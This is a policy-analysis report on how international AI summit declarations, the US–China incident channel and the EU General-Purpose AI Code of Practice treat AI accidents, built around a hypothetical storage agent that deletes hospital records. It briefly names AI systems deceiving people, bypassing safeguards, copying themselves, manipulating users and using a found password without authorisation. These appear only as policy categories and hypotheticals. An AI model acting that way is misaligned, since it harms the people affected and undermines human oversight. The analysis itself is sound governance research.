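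The reasons given for calling the systems of 2023 easy to control are mostly evidence that they were weak. A model that cannot plan or act does little damage, but people might not be able to restrain it if it could. The storage agent can plan and act, and the technician could still have stopped it. If models improve as predicted in the table, accidents of this kind become possible well before anyone loses control of a model.

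One point in the summary does describe such accidents. Without adequate supervision, future systems might "consider actions that their developers would not anticipate or intend". This uses "loss of control" more broadly than the usual definition, because a system can do something unexpected while people can still shut it down. The table's proposed remedies were also useful for ordinary accidents. They included keeping some decisions away from AI systems, avoiding overreliance and testing models rigorously in secure environments.

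Accidents came up at other roundtables too. Participants in the roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expected future systems to do things that their creators did not predict or intend. They also expected models to connect to other systems in so many combinations that developers would struggle to foresee the results before release. These points could easily have led to a discussion of accidents, but the specific danger described in the summary is that people might misuse open models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

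Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute chaired the table on integration into society. Its summary is mostly about democracy, rights and equality, but it also has the most practical advice for the hospital, which is that evaluations should account for the setting in which people use a model and "handle workflows, not just static datasets". Such a test would have the agent clean up a realistic server instead of answering questions about data storage. Participants at the scientists' table thought that AI researchers had a lot to learn from safety engineering.

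*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an outside commentary by Michael Frank for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, shows how easily these categories are confused. It relabels the subject of the loss-of-control table as "rogue AI", which it describes as including systems that take actions their developers did not foresee or intend. The storage agent fits that description, but "rogue" seems too harsh a term for an agent that deleted a folder and promptly reported it.

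Frank also reported a challenge from Kamala Harris, then US vice president, in a speech at the American embassy on the same day. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. If nobody intended the algorithm to work that way, this is an accident as this report uses the term. Frank discussed it under AI's integration into society, along with bias and unemployment. Harris's example shows that a harm can be very serious for its victims even when people remain in control of the system, though it does not show that such accidents are as large as the catastrophes on the summit's agenda.

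### A proposal for accident standards

The summit came closest to a policy on accidents in an idea that it postponed. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. It then lists eight more ambitious topics for future sessions, the fourth of which is that safety policy should also consider "the propensity for accidents and mistakes". Governments could set standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise people, and measure this in a way that others can observe and reproduce.

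A regulator could test the storage agent by having it free up space on copies of typical hospital servers thousands of times and counting the runs in which it deletes something it should have kept. If this happened once in 10,000 runs and 2,000 hospitals each used the agent once a week, they would carry out 104,000 runs a year and could expect about ten such deletions. A government could decide whether ten is too many without asking what anyone intended or whether the agent would resist being switched off.

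The standard would be hard to write. In a simple failure rate, a deleted log file counts as much as a deleted patient archive, so the regulator would have to weigh failures by their consequences. The test servers would also need the kinds of folder that cause trouble, which differ between hospitals. "Surprise" is even harder to measure, because an action that surprises a technician may not surprise the developer. But engineers in other industries deal with similar problems, and a rough standard would at least have put accidents on the agenda of a later summit.

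The next idea on the list was to test AI where people use it, since some risks depend on the setting. For example, critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. At the hospital, a switch would have made little difference because the technician saw no reason to use it.

### What the signatories undertook

In the declaration, the countries "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be transparent. Their agenda is to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them, and to develop national policies in response. They commit to act on frontier risks only "as appropriate". They also promise to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. The declaration has no enforcement mechanism, and a signatory that did nothing about accidents or misuse would break no law.

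Because the declaration was not binding, governments were also free to go further. It lets countries classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, so any signatory could have added a category for accidents to its own list.

On the second day, participating countries agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Several governments and companies also agreed on a plan for state-led testing of new models before release, which testers could in principle use to look for accidents. Multiple participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis, but this was also left for later.

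### The Seoul texts of 2024

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced three main texts on AI risks. The one that covers risks most briefly is the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on 21 May. The leaders wanted to address "the broad range of risks from AI" but named no particular frontier danger, so the declaration neither includes nor excludes accidents. They also supported creating and expanding AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test and study AI models, and promised to work towards cooperation between them.

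A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a more specific text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, is not among the countries listed. The ministers began by calling for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks". They encouraged everyone who develops or deploys AI to assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy its adverse impacts. This fully covers the hospital's lost records, including putting things right afterwards, but the ministers only encouraged these steps.

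The ministers were more selective about severe risks, giving two examples. A model might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might be able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards or copying itself without permission. The storage agent did none of these things. The ministers said severe risks "could" come from these sources, which does not rule out others, but they gave no example of a system that does severe damage while obeying the rules.

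The statement nevertheless improves on Bletchley in two respects. The ministers acknowledged a need to prevent "the misuse or misalignment" of systems with highly advanced agentic capabilities, meaning those that can carry out tasks with some independence. The term "misalignment" is much clearer than "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and it covers the storage agent however the sentence is parsed. In the same sentence, the ministers also called for more evidence about the risks of such agents and suggested meaningful human oversight as a safeguard.

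The ministers also suggested that governments judge a model by its "capabilities, limitations and propensities". A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. This distinction matters for accidents because almost any agent with the right permission can delete a folder, and a hospital using one needs to know how often it deletes the wrong folder. The ministers also suggested considering a model's foreseeable uses and the larger system it is part of. Regulators could assess the risk of accidents quite well with these criteria, but they would have to supply their own reason for treating the result as a severe risk.

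In a paragraph on inclusivity, the ministerial statement lists protection from "disasters and accidents" among the possible benefits of AI. The paragraph does not mention AI as a cause of accidents.

The ministers' main promise was to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the levels at which a risk would be severe if nobody reduced it. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, used biological and chemical weapons as its headline example. The ministers did not mention the failure-rate standard from Bletchley, which would have been a natural candidate for a threshold.

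### The companies' commitments in Seoul

Companies made more detailed promises than governments did. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, has an unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

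Each company agreed to publish, before the French summit, a safety framework on severe risks. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

The commitments do not list any severe risks. Companies are to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", and freeing up disk space is a foreseeable use of a storage agent. Companies may also base a threshold on an estimate of risk or on the setting in which people use the model. The storage agent's developer could therefore set a maximum rate of destructive errors for agents in hospitals and promise to hold back any model that exceeds it. In this respect, the commitments leave more room to cover accidents than the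 governments' own texts do.

The commitments also allow companies to leave accidents out. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and one that considers only weapons and cyber attacks can still publish a framework that meets the requirements. When the UK government announced the commitments, its example of what a framework might examine was "the risk of misuse of technology by bad actors". A company that followed this example would have little reason to measure how often its agents delete things by mistake.

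The hospital could still benefit from the companies' more modest promise to report publicly on their models' limitations and on the areas where people should and should not use them. If the developer had warned that the agent could not judge the importance of unopened files, the hospital might not have let the agent delete them. But the commitments are voluntary, so nothing would have forced the developer to honor them.

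### Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, frontier risks almost disappeared from the joint text. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and market concentration. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities, but the only danger they named in the paragraph on safety was the risk to information integrity. They did not mention accidents, misuse or loss of control.

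The Paris signatories dropped nearly the whole list of risks, so their statement is weak evidence about how governments rank accidents. A text that mentions weapons and runaway systems but not accidents would reflect some choice between them.

The signatories of the 2025 Paris summit statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement contains no thresholds for severe risks, although ministers had hoped for proposals by then. Its concrete projects address other subjects, and include a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study the effects of AI on work. The observatories might notice if unreliable systems caused trouble in workplaces, but that is not their stated purpose.

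Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement, and that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement does not bind its signatories, and EU officials treated it as an "NBI" (non-binding instrument) in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

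The United States returned as a signatory to the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi that February. The declaration's preamble starts from the principle of welfare and happiness for all, and the text again emphasizes sharing the benefits of AI. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the contents as voluntary principles under seven pillars, or "chakras".

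The summit's organisers gained more support than those in Paris, partly because they asked for little of signatories. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations initially signed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. It highlighted several voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capabilities internationally.

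Daily Sabah quoted a sentence on safety that calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust and economic benefit. It doesn't mention attackers or accidents. "Robust" is the word most relevant to the hospital example, but robustness would not necessarily have protected the records, because the storage agent worked smoothly throughout.

### The US–China incident channel

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose governments were both signatories, set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House fact sheet does not say what would count as an incident.

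Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Whether this includes accidents depends on what "threat" means. The UK's 2023 security assessment defined a threat as malicious, which would exclude accidents, but in ordinary use the word also covers dangers nobody intends, such as a failing dam.

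Bessent seems to have had the ordinary sense of "incident" in mind. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that he named two subjects for the channel, unruly agents and cyber attacks by non-state actors. Unruly agents could be cases of accident or loss of control, while the cyber attacks are plainly misuse, so there is no sign that an incident must involve intent. The terms are still loosely defined, however, and Arab48 adds that the White House had not said which agencies would run the channel or how it would work.

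A good reason to keep intent out of the definition is that the affected country may not know it at first. Suppose an American company's AI agent shuts down part of a Chinese port while trying to reschedule deliveries. In the first few hours, Chinese officials can see that American software has damaged their infrastructure, but they can't tell whether anyone ordered it to. A message saying it was an accident, with enough detail to check, may be the most useful message the channel ever carries. If the channel were only for attacks, the Americans would need another way to explain that the damage was accidental.

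Experts who spoke to Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, also expected the channel to cover accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, divided possible incidents into two categories, with deliberate attacks using AI in the first and accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research in the second. The second category is too narrow to include the hospital case, because the agent was doing routine work for a customer rather than AI research.

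Two of the experts suggested quite different triggers. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyber attack that closes a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

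The storage agent had permission for everything it did, so it would never set off Triolo's trigger of unauthorised access, even if it destroyed the records of a thousand hospitals. It could set off Chan's trigger if the damage were large enough and crossed a border. But unauthorised access is easier to recognise early, before anyone knows how much harm has followed. The governments could sensibly use both triggers. Triolo pointed out that they would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

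By November the official language focused slightly more on harm. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech of 10 November in which Bessent said that the US and China had agreed to alert each other directly to "serious incidents". An incident can be serious whether or not anyone intended it, but Bessent did not say how severe it had to be to count. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi were to continue the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen, planned around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November.

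Neither government appears eager to turn the dialogue into rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Xi stressed that AI should always remain under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported, while Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Human control is a worthy aim, but humans were in control throughout the storage agent case.

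### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the White House announced the channel, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms concern who supervises a company's work, and they apply whether or not anyone intended harm. An auditor could examine both how often a company's agents delete files they should keep and how easily criminals can misuse the agents. Whether the auditor does so will depend largely on which risks the company's internal controls cover.

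## How the EU code of practice arrived at four risks

The Bletchley Declaration's wording on misuse and control entered EU law in 2024 through the AI Act. *Recital 110* of the Act says that "international approaches" have so far found a need to attend to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A recital helps people interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. The phrase still mattered because the drafters of the EU's code of practice had to take international approaches into account when they chose which risks to list.

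### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The binding definition of systemic risk is in Article 3(65) of the Act, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues reproduce in the final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Under Article 3(64), these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
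- It has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it and the organisations that use them.

None of these conditions depends on intent, so a large enough accident can be a systemic risk. The first condition is the hardest for an ordinary accident to meet. The storage agent's mistake, for example, does not seem specific to the most advanced models, because a ten-line script can also delete the wrong folder, and a weak model will probably do it more often than a strong one.

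The best reply is that no hospital would let a weak model tidy its server unsupervised. Suppose a model deletes something important once in 1,000 clean-ups. If hospitals trust it with 1,000 clean-ups a week, they can expect one such accident a week. Its successor makes the mistake once in 10,000 clean-ups, but hospitals now trust it with 100,000 a week, so they can expect ten accidents a week. In this sense the risk comes from advanced capabilities, even though each clean-up has become safer. Recital 110 offers some support, since it describes systemic risks as increasing with models' capabilities and reach. But a company could answer that "specific to" means more than "more common with", and the Act does not settle the point.

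Recital 110 is more explicit about accidents than the definition. Its examples of systemic risk begin with negative effects "in relation to major accidents", followed by disruptions to critical sectors and serious consequences for public health. It also lists model reliability among the conditions that influence systemic risk, along with misuse, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. The legislators therefore had in mind both accidents and one of their main causes, unreliable models.

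The dispute over the Bletchley phrase matters less in the recital than in the declaration. Even if "issues of control" means only loss of control, the recital mentions major accidents separately a few lines earlier. The sentence with the phrase also reports only where international attention had gone "so far".

### From six risks to four

Under Article 56 of the Act, the code should identify the types and nature of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources. The AI Office selected independent chairs and vice-chairs to do this. They wrote three drafts before the final text and received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

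The AI Office released the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to Flynn's *First Draft Released of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a note from the law firm Arthur Cox. The draft listed six mandatory risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Companies could identify further risks, and the drafters gave major accidents as their first example. They also asked readers which risks to add to the main list.

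Two of the six entries could cover harm that nobody intended. Discrimination can occur without a malicious user, and the entry on persuasion included large-scale misinformation, which can consist of honest errors. The draft also described the nature of a risk using dimensions that included intent and the actor behind it. The storage agent would have been easy to classify because the actor was an autonomous AI agent and the harm was unintentional.

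In December, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues) cut the list to five. It moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of control, renamed that entry "loss of human oversight", and dropped misinformation from the entry on manipulation. It also removed intent from the scheme for describing risks.

The December entry on discrimination, the most interesting one for accidents, concerned the tendencies of the models themselves, and a note stated that the category "does not include the intentional misuse of models". If a bank uses a model to assess loans, and the model rejects thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity although neither the bank nor the developer wanted this, the harm is an accident. The EU's draft list of mandatory risks therefore included one kind of accident for three months.

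The second draft also came closer than any other version of the code to having a general heading for accidents. Below the mandatory list, it committed companies to considering "risks related to infrastructure and system reliability", such as major accidents, harm from model malfunction or bias, interference with critical infrastructure, harm from models that control physical systems, and single points of failure where many organisations rely on a few models. The storage agent fits reasonably well under malfunction, though its developer might object that it did exactly what the technician asked.

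The drafters published the considerations behind their choice to leave this heading off the mandatory list. Three were practical: whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk, whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least part of it could be assessed. The last consideration favours risks that people already study. A developer in 2024 could find ready-made tests of hacking skill more easily than tests of whether an agent damages a customer's files while doing something else. That may be a good reason to start with hacking, but it also means that risks few people have studied tend to remain neglected.

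The EU published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025, according to *EU's AI Code of Practice* (Maiziere, 2025), written for the trade association techUK. In this draft, the same drafters cut the list to the present four risks. They moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration" and removed the heading on infrastructure and reliability. They kept major accidents as an example of a risk to public health, safety or public security, but dropped malfunction and single points of failure from the list. They also dropped an item on the limitations and potential failures of models from the sources of risk.

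In March, the drafters also added the words "or accidents" to the CBRN entry, which had previously covered only weapons attacks. They said they had "refined and expanded" the risk descriptions but did not comment on this addition.

The final text of July 2025 kept the four risks but strengthened the wording on others. Major accidents are now among the examples that companies "will draw upon" when they look for further systemic risks.

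| Version | Mandatory risks | Place of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Major accidents are an example of further risks that companies may identify |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Companies commit to considering major accidents and model malfunction |
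| March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Major accidents are "for potential consideration"; the CBRN entry includes accidents |
| July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Companies draw upon major accidents as an example; the CBRN entry includes accidents |

In the second and third drafts, the drafters noted that the code might need to differentiate "between intentional and unintentional risks, including instances of misalignment". They also thought that models in agentic systems might one day need additional measures. However, the final list of four does not sort risks by intent.

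### The reasons for a shorter list

The drafters gave two reasons in March for shortening the list. They wanted to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, as Article 3(65) requires. They also thought that some serious risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the rules on AI systems and the General Data Protection Regulation. Both reasons were about risks they had previously considered for the mandatory list. The drafters did not mention accidents in their notes on the changes, so it is unclear whether the same reasons would apply to them.

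The first reason depends on the meaning of "specific", which is disputed. Most accidents are excluded if the word covers only harm that weaker models could not cause, but many are included if it also covers harm that advanced models make much more common or widespread.

The second reason is persuasive when only one hospital is involved. Data protection law already deals with lost patient records, and the company that built the storage agent knows more about the agent's permissions than the model's developer does. But suppose twenty companies build storage agents on the same model, and all the agents treat unopened files as worthless because of something the model learned in training. Each company that notices the problem can add a safeguard to its own product, but only the model's developer can fix the common cause.

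5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, makes a similar argument about the rights of children and other people in its *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). One explanation for the shorter list was that risks to these rights arise more clearly in finished systems than in models. The letter replies that they arise at both levels. Another explanation was that companies would find it easier to comply with a framework many of them already used. The letter disputes this too, saying that all but one of the industry frameworks the drafters had mentioned made no serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content.

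The argument about existing frameworks would also be a poor reason to leave out accidents. Under the Seoul commitments, companies choose which severe risks their frameworks cover. If the EU then builds its list from those frameworks, it won't ask companies to address the risks they chose not to study. However, a list that no company knows how to apply would create a lot of paperwork and do little to improve safety.

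Some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the third draft on legal grounds. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) complained to the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They argued that the drafters had confused deciding which models the rules cover with assessing those models' risks. In their view, whether a model is covered depends on its capabilities or its size and reach. Once it is covered, they argued, the company must consider any systemic risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, without narrowing these further by severity.

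If the negotiators are right, the storage agent's accident is much easier to include, because once the underlying model falls under the rules, nobody has to show that only an advanced model could have deleted the records. Their argument is weakest on the text of Article 3(65), which the drafters had to work from, even though the negotiators know what they meant to agree. That text puts the condition about high-impact capabilities in the definition of the risk itself. The letter quotes other parts of the definition but omits that condition.

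"Entirely voluntary" was also an overstatement, because the third draft required companies to select other systemic risks if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose them and if the risks were specific to its high-impact capabilities. The drafters encouraged this misreading, however, by writing elsewhere of additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate". Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* likewise described discrimination as having moved from a compulsory list to an optional one.

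Most of this criticism was about rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, pointed out that Recital 110 names discrimination and harm to privacy, neither of which was among the four risks. The same argument applies to major accidents, which the recital names first. The negotiators quoted that passage, but only in a footnote. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the drafters had kept two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk. The drafters were therefore under pressure both to add risks and to reconsider those already on the list.

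### What the four definitions cover

Appendix 1.4 of the final text defines the four specified systemic risks. Three of the definitions open with a general sentence and then give examples after the words "This includes". According to the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum list to which other items can be added, so an accident can fall under a definition even if all the examples are about attackers. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

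The definition of **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)** risk is the only one of the four that mentions accidents, covering risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". A model would help cause such an accident if it gave a chemist faulty instructions and the chemist, following them in good faith, released a toxic gas.

It is less clear whether a model "enables" an accident that it causes itself. Suppose the hospital also has an agent that manages old equipment, and the agent marks a disused radiotherapy machine as ordinary scrap. Workers at a scrapyard cut it open and expose themselves to the radioactive source inside. "Enabling" is a slightly odd word for this, because nobody asked the agent for help with radioactive material. But it would be strange to cover an accident that results from a model's bad advice and exclude the same accident when the model acts on its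 own bad judgement. Including both fits the chapter's purpose better, if the risk is large enough to be systemic.

The examples in the definition are about making it easier for malicious actors to obtain and use dangerous materials, or increasing the impact someone can achieve with them. A company that tests only for these examples will learn whether its model can help a terrorist, but not necessarily whether it recognises a radiotherapy machine. The definition also covers accidents only if they involve these materials, so it would exclude the loss of a hospital's patient records, however many patients came to harm.

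The code's definition of loss of control covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes unintended harm, since developers rarely want to lose control of their own models. Possible origins include misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking behaviour.

The best argument for including ordinary accidents rests on the word "reliably". People might be able to shut a model down at any time but not direct it reliably, because it keeps misunderstanding what they want. If losing any one of the three abilities is enough, a model that often causes damage while carrying out instructions could qualify. The argument is stronger when accidents are more frequent. One bad deletion in 10,000 clean-ups suggests that people can direct the model fairly well, whereas one in ten suggests they can't.

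But the definition refers to "losing" an ability, which fits a model that escapes direction better than one that never followed directions very well. Appendix 1.3 also lists unreliability separately as a source of risk, which would hardly be necessary if every unreliable model already counted as loss of control. It seems best to reserve the heading for models whose failures are so frequent or so hard to correct that people cannot control them with instructions.

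In some respects, the earlier drafts were better suited to covering accidents. The drafts of December and March referred to an inability to "oversee and control" autonomous models, and the third draft named technical failures as a possible cause of loss of control. The final text mentions neither oversight nor technical failures. Even so, neither earlier wording would have clearly covered the hospital case, because the technician could oversee the agent but had no reason to watch it.

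The definition of **cyber offence** covers risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and its examples involve helping malicious actors or making offensive operations more effective. The obvious case is a person who attacks a power grid with a model's help, but the definition does not say that the attacker has to be a person. If an agent breaks into a network on its own initiative, one can argue that the model's capabilities enabled the attack.

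The glossary in the third draft supports this argument. It defined a cyberattack as an unauthorised action against computer infrastructure that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its content. Most of the examples it gave suggest criminals, but the definition requires only that the action be unauthorised, not that it be intended to harm. If the storage agent had found a password in an old email and used it to clear space on another hospital's server, that would have met the definition. The original deletion did not meet it, because the agent had permission.

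Even with such a broad definition of an attack, wiping one server is neither large-scale nor sophisticated. Tests of hacking ability are also the wrong tests for most accidents, because they measure whether a model can break into a network, not whether it would do so when a user has asked for something harmless.

**Harmful manipulation** covers risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The word "strategic" suggests that someone plans the distortion and wants the result. A model that invents a fact about a medicine also distorts its readers' beliefs, but the error isn't strategic.

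A harder case is a health chatbot that has learned in training that users like reassurance and persuades thousands of them not to see a doctor, although its developer never wanted this. The March wording could have covered the chatbot if it used manipulative or deceptive techniques, because that wording applied "irrespective of the intention of the AI system provider or deployer" and mentioned models' propensity to manipulate. The final definition includes neither passage. It does not rule out calling a model's learned habit of telling people what they want to hear a strategy, but a company could reasonably read it differently.

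The table applies the four definitions to these cases, on the assumption that each happens on a large enough scale to be systemic.

| Unintended harm | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The storage agent deletes patient records | No | Only if such failures are very frequent | No; it had permission | No |
| An agent sends a radioactive source to a scrapyard | Probably | Only if such failures are very frequent | No | No |
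| The storage agent clears another hospital's server with a password it found | No | Doubtful; people can still stop it | Doubtful | No |
| A chatbot invents a fact about a medicine | No | No | No | No |
| A chatbot reassures sick users so that they stay away from doctors | No | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |

### Where accidents appear in the appendices

Companies start their own lists of further systemic risks from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These types come from Article 3(65) and don't depend on intent. The code then gives a long series of examples, starting with "risks of major accidents".

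The glossary does not define "major accident". In ordinary use, the phrase suggests an explosion at a chemical plant more readily than a deleted folder, even if losing the folder delays treatment for thousands of patients. A company that wants to assess destructive agents may therefore find other examples in Appendix 1.1 more useful for the hospital case, particularly the risks to critical sectors and to the protection of personal data.

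The company then has to decide whether the risk is systemic, using Appendix 1.2. The appendix lists three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65), and six contributing ones. A fault that makes storage agents delete patient records in thousands of hospitals would have most of the six. The risk grows with the model's reach, and the agents could delete records faster than anyone could respond. Nobody could recover the records without other backups. A single faulty update could trigger the deletions everywhere, and hospitals that turned patients away could overload their neighbours. The remaining contributing characteristic is that the risk increases with the model's capabilities, which depends on whether greater trust in better models outweighs their lower error rate. However, the risk does not count as systemic if the company concludes that it is not specific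 to high-impact capabilities, because that characteristic is essential.

Appendix 1.3 lists sources of systemic risk, which clearly include causes of accidents. The propensities in Appendix 1.3.2 include "misalignment with human intent", "lack of performance reliability", a tendency to hallucinate, and poor coordination with other AI systems. They also include "lawlessness", which covers acting without reasonable regard to the legally protected interests of the people affected. This definition fits an agent that destroys patients' records because it gave no thought to the patients, even though it sounds like a description of a criminal.

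Appendix 1.3.3 adds features of the setting, such as the tools a model can use, the level of human oversight, and the use of a model for jobs that do not match its capabilities or propensities. Together, these entries describe fairly well how the hospital lost its records. The agent misunderstood what the technician wanted, had permission to delete files, and worked without supervision.

The UK government's 2023 discussion paper had also treated unreliability as a factor that makes other risks worse. The EU arrangement has the same weakness, since a company can regard unreliability mainly as a possible cause of loss of control or a CBRN accident. But companies also use the code's sources of risk to decide which risks belong on their own lists, a role the sources did not have in the UK paper. The glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination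 with other factors". A company can therefore add harm from an unreliable agent to its list even if there is no attacker and the agent has not escaped control, provided the company accepts that the harm would be systemic.

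## What developers must do about listed and unlisted risks

Most of what a developer must do about a risk depends on whether the developer decides that the risk is systemic. Article 55(1) of the AI Act places four duties on providers of the most advanced models, currently those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (CSET, 2025). Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The duty to assess and mitigate covers only systemic risks.

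The safety chapter of the EU code turns these duties into a process. A signatory completes the full process before placing a model on the market and again after material changes, with lighter tests in between. The process always covers four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Any other risk is covered only once the developer has identified it as systemic, but it then gets almost the same treatment.

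### From identification to the report

A signatory must assess loss of control even if it is sure its model could never escape control. For risks other than the four listed, Samwald and colleagues describe a process in which the developer identifies the risks its model could pose, drawing on examples such as major accidents, and keeps those that meet the Act's three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A risk that fails any of these conditions is excluded, however severe it is for its victims.

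During this search, the developer has to consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. The AI Office could therefore publish a warning about destructive agents without amending the code, and every signatory would have to consider the warning. A signatory could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

Two of the code's recitals make that conclusion harder to defend for the storage agent. One says assessments should include the software that developers can foresee others building the model into. A developer therefore can't ignore deletions just because another company gave the agent its permissions. The other recital invokes the precautionary principle and says developers should extrapolate current adoption rates when identifying risks. If a developer expects ten times as many hospitals to use such agents next year, it should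 assess the risk at that scale.

For each identified risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. It decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and level of detail are appropriate. A scenario about a model copying itself to another server covers one form of loss of control, but the code does not specifically require a scenario about deleted files.

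The developer then runs state-of-the-art tests under conditions that match the model's expected use, so a model intended for storage agents should be tested with a working delete command. The tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour, so someone testing for loss of control might discover that the model deletes too much. That would be partly luck, because the exploration is meant to improve understanding of the risk under test. Independent outside evaluators normally test the model as well, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

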